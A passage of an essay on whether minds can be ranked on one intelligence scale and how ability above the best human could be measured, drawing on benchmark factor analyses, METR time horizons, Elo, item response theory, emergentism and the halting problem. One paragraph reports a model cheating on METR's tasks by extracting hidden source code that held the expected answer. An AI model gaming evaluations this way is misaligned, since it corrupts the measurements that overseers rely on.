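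They also predict that we will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as our brains work differently from theirs. This doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, because a mind could be very different from ours and still surpass us on every one of them.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had already attacked the single scale more sweepingly in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He complained that technical people draw intelligence as if it were loudness, from a mouse at the quiet end to a genius at the loud end. He challenged them to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel, he wrote, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do. He concluded that there is no ladder of intelligence and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

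He argues that all living species have been evolving for the same length of time, so none is higher than another. But a cheetah is faster than a tortoise even though both have been evolving equally long. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That is often true if the two have equal resources. But a modern phone is a better calculator and a better camera than many of the separate devices sold fifty years ago. A mind with much greater resources than ours might similarly beat us at tasks for which our brains are specialised.

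Kelly's examples show that we can't rank every pair of minds, but they don't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. The phrase has a clear meaning for a mind that dominates every human on a stated set of tasks, whether or not such a mind exists. Kelly's own alternative picture also allows for such comparisons. In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, an essay on his website The Technium, he imagines kinds of mind as separate hills, with better minds of each kind higher up, so one mind can still rank above another on the same hill.

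### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity, have been criticized for treating intelligence as a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that it isn't one, that progress may meet bottlenecks, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they write that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open up between machines and humans.

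This is a good reply to the claim that one mind can be far above another only if all minds lie on one scale. It also fits the way people compare animals. They judge humans to be more intelligent than squirrels even if squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are. Suppose a person outscores a squirrel by half a point on each of 99 tasks, and the squirrel outscores the person by half a point on remembering acorns. The squirrel comes out ahead only if that task counts for more than the other 99 put together. The person therefore stays ahead under almost any weights we would consider, unlike agents A and B, whose order changed when two games swapped weights.

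Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that human intelligence put people on the moon, but this example mixes the abilities of one mind with those of a civilisation. The moon landings took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of accumulated science, and a person who grew up alone would achieve far less. The gap between one human and one chimpanzee is real, but we can't judge its size by comparing a rocket with a stick for catching termites. The comparison removes one reason for thinking a similar gap above us is impossible, but it gives no evidence that such a gap is likely.

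### Do abilities rise together?

The choice of weights matters much less if minds that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else. Among people, this is true to a considerable extent. Psychologists measure how far it holds by finding the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. With ten unrelated tests, the best total would capture only about 10% of that variation. If everyone's result on one test determined their results on all the others in a straight-line relationship, it would capture all of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is typically 40 to 60%.

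The share of variation explained by a single factor is usually higher for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers test these models on standard sets of problems called benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looks at the most advanced models and puts the figure at 79.4%. *GIM* (2026) scores models in seven categories of thinking and finds that models with high overall scores do well in most categories.

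Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a school, children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, early language models were bad at nearly all tasks, and recent ones are much better at them. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he removed the effect of release dates, the figure fell to 77%, so release dates explain only part of the agreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to agree more.

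Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. It explained only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released from September 2024 onwards, but he had just four such models and says this is too few to confirm the change. The high figure in *One Capability or Many?*, from a more recent set of models, counts against his suggestion. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes researchers' disagreement about the number of factors to the changing population of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little of what minds can do.

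Even a stable general factor wouldn't prove that there is one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed more than a century ago that human test scores would correlate if each test drew on a different sample of many small abilities, because the samples would overlap. Language models' scores could also correlate because developers improve many unrelated abilities at once, since their customers want them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this a "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, in which one ability improves performance on everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

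Some evidence supports the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a weak second factor in its data that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were better at tasks such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level suggested. This pattern matched what the company seemed to be working on. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, along with some variation it did not explain. With that factor accounted for, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of factual accuracy. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports sharper irregularities, including benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These findings fit a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone.

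The difference matters for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a model that improves on every benchmark will probably improve on other tasks too. In a contingent world, it may improve only on the tasks its developers have worked on.

Another problem with using these correlations to rank all minds is that they were found among language models or among people, so they don't show how a language model compares with a person. Suppose three people take two tests and score (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), while three machines score (10, 1), (20, 2) and (30, 3). Within each group, the two scores rise together perfectly, and one number is enough to rank everybody. Across all six, the correlation is slightly negative, at about −0.2. The best machine scores higher than the weakest person on both tests, but it scores higher than the middle person on the first test and lower on the second.

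Real language models seem to be in a similar position. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds that different AI systems have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. Language and factual memory are among their strongest abilities. Among their weakest is understanding that objects continue to exist when hidden, which human infants learn before they can speak. This uneven profile is good evidence for what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, and it is compatible with a strong general factor among AI systems.

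Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, which has no maximum score. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. The index is a reasonable way to compare general-purpose language models, but using it for every possible mind would assume that they all have similar profiles of abilities. It would also leave open how to test ability above the best human.

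### Partial orders

We can rank more pairs than dominance allows if we rule out some weights as unreasonable. Agent B ranks above agent A only if the guessing game carries more than 8/11 (about 73%) of the total weight. If we agree that none of the three games should count for more than half, A ranks above B whatever the exact weights are.

We can rank one mind above another whenever every reasonable set of weights puts the first ahead. This gives a partial order, in which, as Sen said, we can rank some pairs and not others. The more sets of weights we allow, the fewer pairs we can rank. If we allow only one set, we get Legg and Hutter's complete scale, and if we allow them all, we are left with dominance.

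A partial order can still contain ascending scales. If we improve a mind's memory without taking anything away, the new mind will dominate the old one on any set of tasks where memory helps and never hurts. Repeating this with other improvements would give a series of minds, each above the last. Dominance carries over from one step to the next, so the last mind in the series dominates the first, but only if we use the same tasks throughout. If one mind dominates a second at mathematics, and the second dominates a third at languages, we can't tell from this how the first compares with the third.

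Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine fits this approach well, because a machine that surpasses every human at all human intellectual activities dominates every human on those activities. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only "virtually all" domains, and comparisons that allow exceptions can form a cycle. Suppose three minds score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three tasks. The first beats the second on two tasks, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. With 100 tasks, we can arrange 100 minds in a circle so that each beats the next on 99 of the tasks.

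A series of machines could therefore return to its starting point even if each machine surpassed the previous one in virtually all domains. This is unlikely in practice, because each machine in such a circle has to lose most of the previous one's ability at one task while improving slightly at the others. Still, anyone judging a long series of improvements should compare the last machine directly with the first, and consider how much ability each machine loses as well as how many tasks it improves at.

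A partial order also doesn't show how far apart two minds are. We can say that one mind solves twice as many problems of a certain kind as another, but not that it is twice as intelligent. The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition therefore has to apply to performance in each domain.

Minds above the human range can't always be ranked in a single order. Suppose the best human scores (4, 4) on two tasks. Minds that score (10, 6) and (6, 10) both outscore every human on both tasks, but neither outscores the other on both. If reasonable ways of weighting the tasks rank these two minds differently, there is no answer to which is more intelligent, even though both are clearly more intelligent than any human.

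## How can ability be measured above the best human?

If two students answer every question on an exam correctly, the exam can't show which of them is better. Their teacher needs harder questions, and she usually judges how hard a question is by how many earlier students got it right. This method fails for a mind more able than everyone who has taken the test. Testing such a mind requires questions that nobody has answered correctly, and the share of people who get a question right is zero whether it is slightly or far beyond human ability.

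Many tests of AI systems use a human-anchored scale, whose units come from human performance, such as the share of people who succeed at a task or the time a person needs to complete it. These scales make a machine's results easy to understand, but they stop working near the top of the human range.

### Counting the people who succeed

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for rating how hard a question is. It has 18 scales, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or volume, which depends on how long a competent person needs to read and finish the task. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and we have to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding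 other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a guide to the levels of each scale and had a language model, GPT-4o, use the guides to rate 16,108 questions. They define a system's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, when the questions make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of very hard questions would lower its percentage of correct answers but leave its ability at about 4.3. Testing more systems would not change its ability either.

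The top category on each scale, "5+", covers level 5 and everything above it. Zhou and colleagues intend the scales to continue without end, so they need a rule to define higher levels. They noticed that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a knowledge question at level l (one in 1,000 at level 4), and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. Under their more exact rule, a question is at level l if at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. At level 10, each group would need ten billion people, which exceeds the world's population.

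Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, turned the rule of thumb into a definition. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success gets rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

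Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from tests that particular groups had taken. They used the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, the free ICAR cognitive tests, and 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had answered. They asked five language models to estimate how the whole world would do. In one PISA question, for example, pupils have to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The models received the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils, and had to allow for differences between those pupils and the rest of the world, such as age, schooling and health.

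To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the older test-takers, and had them estimate the rate for everyone who took the test, which was already known. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, better than the error of about 7 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, and most did worse than the same assumption, which was off by about 13.

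This check doesn't cover the step from a sample to the whole world, where the models disagreed. On the TIMSS questions, one model's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' real results by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' estimates differed by about 44. Even an error of 3 points would be too large near the top of the scale, because with a base of 10, levels 3 and 6 correspond to success rates of 0.1% and 0.0001%, which are less than a tenth of a point apart.

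Romero and colleagues also found that no single base fits every scale. In their comparison of ADeLe's levels with the estimated success rates, each extra level made success about 32 times rarer for volume, 5.1 times rarer for knowledge, and only 1.6 times rarer for comprehension, a factor they describe as close to 1. Going from level 1 to level 5 therefore makes success about a million times rarer for volume, but less than seven times rarer for comprehension.

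We can now work out where the scale ends. The rarest possible success is by one living person out of about 8.2 billion, so the highest level is log_B(8,200,000,000):

| Scale | Base | Level at which one living person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule of thumb | 10 | 9.9 |
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14.0 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 48.6 |

Above these levels p is zero, and zero has no logarithm, so the definition can't assign levels to problems that nobody alive can solve, or rank them. A machine that solved them all would be off the scale, and we couldn't tell how far. The figure of 48.6 is also a reason to be cautious about the fitted bases, since nobody knows what a comprehension question at level 48 would look like.

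We could try to extend the scale by imagining more people. If one person in a trillion would solve a problem, its level with a base of 10 would be 12, even though there have never been a trillion people. But we would have to guess how rare such ability is, and there may be problems that no one could solve however many people we imagine, just as a trillion chimpanzees would presumably not include one that could prove that √2 is not a fraction.

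The scale also measures how rare success is among humans, which isn't the same as how hard a task is. About one person in 100,000 speaks Faroese, so asking for the Faroese word for "cow" is a level 5 question on a base-10 scale, although any four-year-old in the Faroe Islands can answer it. The top of the scale also depends on the size of the population. Around 1800, when there were roughly a billion people, it would have been 9.0 instead of 9.9, but the problems were no easier.

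*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) avoids success rates by comparing a system with teams of human experts. It divides the system's average lead on a group of tasks by the uncertainty in that average, and counts the system as superhuman on that group if the result reaches a threshold such as 2. This is a reasonable way to check that a lead isn't due to luck, but it doesn't measure the size of the lead. A system whose average lead is a tenth of the lead's typical variation between tasks scores 2 on 400 tasks and 10 on 10,000.

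### Timing the people who succeed

A scale based on time seems to have more room at the top, because there is always a longer time. The best-known is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave AI systems the same tasks, and fitted a curve to show how each system's success rate fell as the human time rose. A system that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour, though it may need only minutes to do the one-hour tasks itself.

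*interpreting the metr time horizons post* explains why this method is attractive. Most tests are useful for only a few years because they are too hard for early systems and too easy for later ones. METR used the time tasks take humans as a common unit, so it could put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as a system that writes complex programs.

But people still have to do the long tasks. When METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. A system with a 50% chance of completing each of those five would complete at least four about 19% of the time by luck, and at most one equally often. METR therefore put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, and said it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with those tasks.

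METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Estimating these times avoids paying experts to spend months on a task, but it means that human performance is no longer measured. The method also can't cover tasks that no person could ever finish, because they have no human completion time to estimate.

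Equal steps on the time scale aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for them than tasks taking people 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

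The horizon also depends on which tasks we choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a horizon of no more than a few hours, months after METR had measured at least 16 hours for another company's model. The agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

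In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks. He is right that we shouldn't take 16 hours as a measure of general ability, but it may still be accurate for the tasks METR used. METR's newer tasks, some of which need judgement, support this reading. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the systems were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A system can therefore exceed what METR's software tasks can measure while still being worse than people at other tasks.

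Capable systems can also score well without doing the task. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases, so a single figure would not have been very informative.

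### Doing familiar tasks better

If people can complete a task, we can still measure whether a machine completes it more efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar abstract puzzles and is designed to measure how efficiently a system learns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The model scored 99.9% overall with software designed for OpenAI's models but only 62.7% with the test's neutral software, so the software around the model accounts for part of the higher score.

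We understand what it means for this result to be above a human baseline, because the puzzles and the way of counting actions are the same for people and machines. The result also fits Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. But every puzzle has a shortest solution. If the shortest solution takes 20 actions and the best person needs 40, no mind can be more than twice as efficient as that person on that puzzle, however intelligent it is.

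A timed contest leaves more room for scores above the best human's. To test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. If a system beat the best human time so far, we could say by how many seconds. We couldn't convert those seconds into an amount of ability, because each further second is usually harder to save than the last. Like the puzzles, the contest covers only work that people can already do.

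### Comparing machines with each other

Chess players solved part of this problem long ago by rating players on their results against one another. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

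A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points below her opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. If she is 800 points below, it is 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 0.01, which is one win or two draws in about a hundred games. Players who score better than expected gain rating points, and players who score worse lose them.

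No human has to play near the top of this scale. If one program beats the world champion, a second beats the first, and a third beats the second, each can be rated higher than the player it beat. As long as they all play under the same rules, the ratings still measure the ability to win at chess.

It is much harder to say how far the programs are above people. The record human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best programs are rated above 3,500 on lists of chess programs, but these numbers come from separate groups of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so we could add 1,000 points to every program's rating without changing any prediction about games between programs. Only games between programs and people can establish the distance between the two groups, and strong players have little reason to play rated games they will almost certainly lose.

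We couldn't learn much from such one-sided games anyway. Suppose a grandmaster loses 100 games in a row to a program. If we ignore draws, this would happen about 4% of the time with a rating gap of 600 points, 73% of the time with a gap of 1,000, and practically always with a gap of 3,000. The result makes a small gap unlikely, but we couldn't use it to distinguish between large ones.

We could compare people with programs too strong for them to beat by using weaker programs, which sometimes lose to people, as a link. This assumes that differences in ability add up. If A scores ten points for every one of B's, and B does the same against C, then A should score a hundred for every one of C's. That may be wrong if a program beats other programs by exploiting weaknesses that people don't have.

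Outside games, ratings may not measure ability. Some websites rate language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers to a question and asking which is better, so the ratings measure what visitors prefer. If two models each offer a proof that a visitor can't follow, she may choose the one that is more pleasant to read. These ratings are therefore of little use for measuring models whose work visitors can't judge.

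### Linking one test to the next

Most tests involve questions rather than opponents, but we can treat a question much like an opponent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard formula from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse test results. The chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

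Here θ is the ability of the person or machine, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of scores on many benchmarks, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

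A small example shows how this extends a scale. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a = 1:

- System A scores 50% on the easy benchmark. We call its ability 0, so the benchmark's difficulty is also 0.
- System B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 2. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.
- System C scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts its ability at 4.

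The easy benchmark could hardly have measured C, because a system with an ability of 4 would score about 98% on it and one with an ability of 5 about 99%. But B took both benchmarks, so we can use B to compare C with A. When C's successors score close to 100% on the hard benchmark, researchers can extend the scale by adding an even harder one, without needing to know how people would do on the new benchmark.

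Linking benchmarks can go wrong, as Wedgwood's link between his clay gauge and mercury thermometers did. If the easy benchmark mostly tests reasoning and the hard one mostly tests specialist knowledge, the calculation still produces a number for C, but that number doesn't measure how much better C reasons than A. Under the four-part test for extending a concept, we should first check that the two benchmarks rank systems similarly where both can tell them apart. Similar rankings are good evidence that the benchmarks measure the same ability in that range, but we need to check again when we add the next benchmark.

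Even with sound links, the index ranks systems more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI research has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. In the example, we could stretch the top of the scale so that C's ability was 10 instead of 4, and change the formula to match. Every predicted score and the order of the systems would stay the same, but the step from B to C would become four times as large as the step from A to B. We can't tell from the scores alone which spacing is right.

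Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been rising on the index about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if that describes the index well, to conclude that the models' ability is growing twice as fast, we must also assume that a point near the top of the index represents the same gain in ability as a point lower down. We don't need that assumption to claim that newer models are better than older ones.

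### Problems that nobody has solved

Researchers can also test a system on open problems, without knowing the answers themselves, as long as they can recognise a correct answer when they see one. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Nobody found a counterexample until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published this one:

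27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Anyone can check the answers to some mathematics problems with a calculator. The checker doesn't have to be as good at mathematics as the solver, so this kind of test can keep working above the human range.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, is a test of this kind. It has 68 open problems and is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing such problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 in a run with a fixed budget.

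Those two solutions are real results that no person had found, but they don't show that the model is a better mathematician than any human. People score zero on this test because its makers included only problems that people hadn't solved. Suppose a family leaves 20 crossword clues unanswered and a neighbour solves 2 of them. The neighbour may be no better at crosswords than the family, and might have failed at clues they found easy. For a fair comparison, mathematicians would have to spend similar effort on the same 68 problems, and they might solve a few as well.

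We also don't know how difficult the problems are. Dozens of specialists may have tried and failed to solve some of them, while others may have had little attention. Lander and Parkin found their counterexample by computer search, so even a famous problem may need more calculation than insight. A record of who has tried a problem, and for how long, would give some idea of its difficulty. Counting solutions can still show that one system is better than another on the same problems with the same budget, but once solutions are public, later systems may have learned them.

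Solving open problems is part of what mathematicians do, so this test stays close to the ability we started with. But it leaves out much of what distinguishes great mathematicians from good ones. Checking an equation takes minutes, but Dedekind's theory of ideals was valuable because it explained so much else, and nobody could have checked that on the day he published it.

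## Can the higher levels be deduced from the lower ones?

We can't test a mind before it exists, so we can only reason from the levels we know to the ones above them. We might deduce that a higher level exists, what its general properties are, or what it contains.

In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev inferred from a gap between silicon and tin in his table of the elements that an unknown element belonged there. He predicted that it would have an atomic weight of about 72 and be about 5.5 times as dense as water. Clemens Winkler found the element, germanium, in 1886, and both figures were close. But Mendeleev could not have learned from his table that people would make transistors out of germanium.

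Mendeleev also knew the elements on both sides of the gap, whereas on an ascending scale of minds we know only the lower neighbours.

### Deity and the smell of ammonia

In the early twentieth century, the British emergentists argued that nature has levels with qualities that nobody could have worked out from the level below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* counts Alexander, an Australian-born philosopher, among the movement's founders. He held that matter arises from space and time, life from matter, and mind from life. The encyclopedia's *Emergent Properties* quotes his view that we must accept life with "natural piety", because it "admits no explanation".

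In *Deity and God*, a chapter of his *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), Alexander asked what comes after mind. He called the next quality "deity", whatever it turns out to be. The word is relative, so for a living creature without a mind, deity would be mind.

Alexander was sure that the next level, deity, would come. He argued that time is infinite, that it has already produced matter, life and mind, and that nothing about mind suggests it is the last in the series. He also claimed to know some general facts about deity. It will depend on mind as mind depends on life, so a being that has it will also have a mind and a living body. But he thought that deity itself won't be a greater mind, and that picturing God as an enlarged human spirit is the same mistake as thinking that mind is only a kind of life. He held that we can't know what deity is like, because we would first have to become gods.

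Alexander's argument that there must be a next level is weak. A few steps in a series don't guarantee another, and neither does infinite time, since a clock could run for ever without doing anything new. His deity is also different from what people usually mean by superintelligence. A machine that outdid us at every intellectual task would still have a mind, so in his scheme it could belong to our level.

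In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) gave a more careful account of why we might be unable to deduce what a higher level contains. He pointed out that to predict how a whole will behave, we need to know how its parts behave separately and how their effects combine. For example, if two taps share a pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is on, so we can't assume that together they will deliver the sum of what each delivers alone.

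We can predict how a clock will behave without ever having seen one, because the rules for combining springs and wheels also hold for things that aren't clocks. Chemistry seemed different to Broad. As far as anyone then knew, chemists had to study silver chloride itself to discover its properties, because they could not work them out from silver, chlorine, or any other compound of either.

Broad illustrated the difference with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the properties of compounds are emergent, the archangel can't predict those of silver chloride any better than we can. If they follow from general laws about particles, he can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, in what proportions, and that it dissolves readily in water. But even then he can't deduce its smell. He can predict what ammonia does to the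 lining of the nose and to the nerves, but he wouldn't know that a smell goes with those changes unless he had smelled ammonia or somebody had told him.

### What later science explained

The standard reply to the emergentists is that physicists soon explained what Broad thought might never be explained. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, and others extended the work to larger molecules. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin concluded that "chemical properties are not emergent", and attributed the movement's fall to quantum mechanics.

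Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, reject McLaughlin's history. They argue that philosophers' criticisms ended the movement, and that many quantum physicists were friendly to it. But they don't contest his claim that chemical properties can be explained, which is the claim that counts against Broad's example.

They also quote a remark by the philosopher Ernest Nagel that explains what went wrong. Physicists could not use the classical theory of a solid's parts to derive how much heat the solid absorbs, but they could derive it using quantum theory. Whether we can deduce a property therefore depends on which theory of the parts we have. Broad was careful to add "so far as we know" to his claims about silver chloride. Niels Bohr was less careful in 1933, when he wrote that the existence of life is an elementary fact that nobody can explain.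 Biologists have since explained a great deal of it, including how living things copy their genes. When someone says a higher level is underivable, we should ask whether they have shown this or only failed to derive it so far.

The reply has limits, though. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, two substances whose molecules contain the same atoms (three carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen) in different arrangements. To calculate a molecule's properties, physicists start from the Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy of its particles. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (2023) points out that substances like these two have the same Hamiltonian, so nobody can strictly derive the difference between them from it. In practice, chemists first use what they know from chemistry to decide where the nuclei go and then calculate the rest, so their explanation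 of the higher level relies partly on knowledge from that level.

Quantum mechanics also did not make it possible to deduce the smell of ammonia from its structure. Computer models can now predict quite well how people will describe the smell of an unfamiliar molecule, but they are trained on thousands of descriptions that people have already given, which is the help Broad said the archangel would need.

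Higher minds may resemble either the clock or silver chloride. If increases in memory and speed always combined in the same way, we could predict the abilities of a mind with far more of both. But a small improvement in memory might make a new method of reasoning practical, and then we would learn little about how memory and reasoning work together by measuring them separately.

### Questions that no computer can answer

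A later discovery may overturn a claim that nobody can derive some property of nature from a lower level. Some examples from logic don't have this problem, because logicians have proved that the lower level can't do what the higher one does.

One of these concerns whether a computer program will ever stop. We can write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If we knew whether it would stop, we could answer a question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742, whether any such number exists. But if the program never stops, we can't find that out by running it.

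The halting problem asks for a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936, in effect, that no program can solve it:

1. Suppose that a program H can always tell whether a given program would stop when we run it on a given input.
2. We can then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If it would, D runs for ever. If it wouldn't, D stops.
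3. Now run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is therefore wrong about D, so there can be no program like H.

In 1939 Turing described machines with an added part, which he called an oracle, that gives the right answers to questions no ordinary machine can decide. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine could answer Goldbach's question at once. But these machines have a halting problem of their own. The proof for ordinary machines also works for machines with this oracle, and it shows that none of them can tell, in every case, whether such machines will stop. That takes a stronger oracle, but machines with that oracle have yet another halting problem, and so on without end.

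An example shows what the stronger oracle adds. Suppose a program takes a number n, searches for two primes above n that differ by 2, and stops when it finds them. It stops for every n exactly when there are infinitely many such pairs. A machine with the first oracle can check whether the program stops for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on, and halt if it reaches an n for which the program never stops. If there is no such n, the machine runs forever. The second oracle can determine whether the machine halts, and therefore whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

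We can deduce much more about these levels than Samuel Alexander could about deity. We can prove that each level is above the one before it and describe exactly which questions it answers. We can also get some of the answers, because if a program stops, we can learn this by running it long enough. But we have no general method for finding the rest.

The proof establishes that the levels exist as mathematical objects, like very large numbers. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, and there may be no physical process that works as one. The levels therefore don't describe the difference between today's computers and more intelligent ones. With enough time and memory, a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, and neither can solve the halting problem. The physicist David Wolpert has used the same hierarchies to ask what lies beyond human thought.

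### Stating the next step without proving it

In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a similar limit on what a mathematical theory can prove. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program could list, and that can prove the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. Gödel showed how to represent proofs by numbers, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. Let Con(T) be the statement that no number represents a proof in T that 0 = 1, which amounts to saying that T is consistent.

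Gödel's second theorem is that if T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T). The argument starts from a sentence G that says, in effect, "T does not prove G":

1. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. This is part of Gödel's first theorem.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G".
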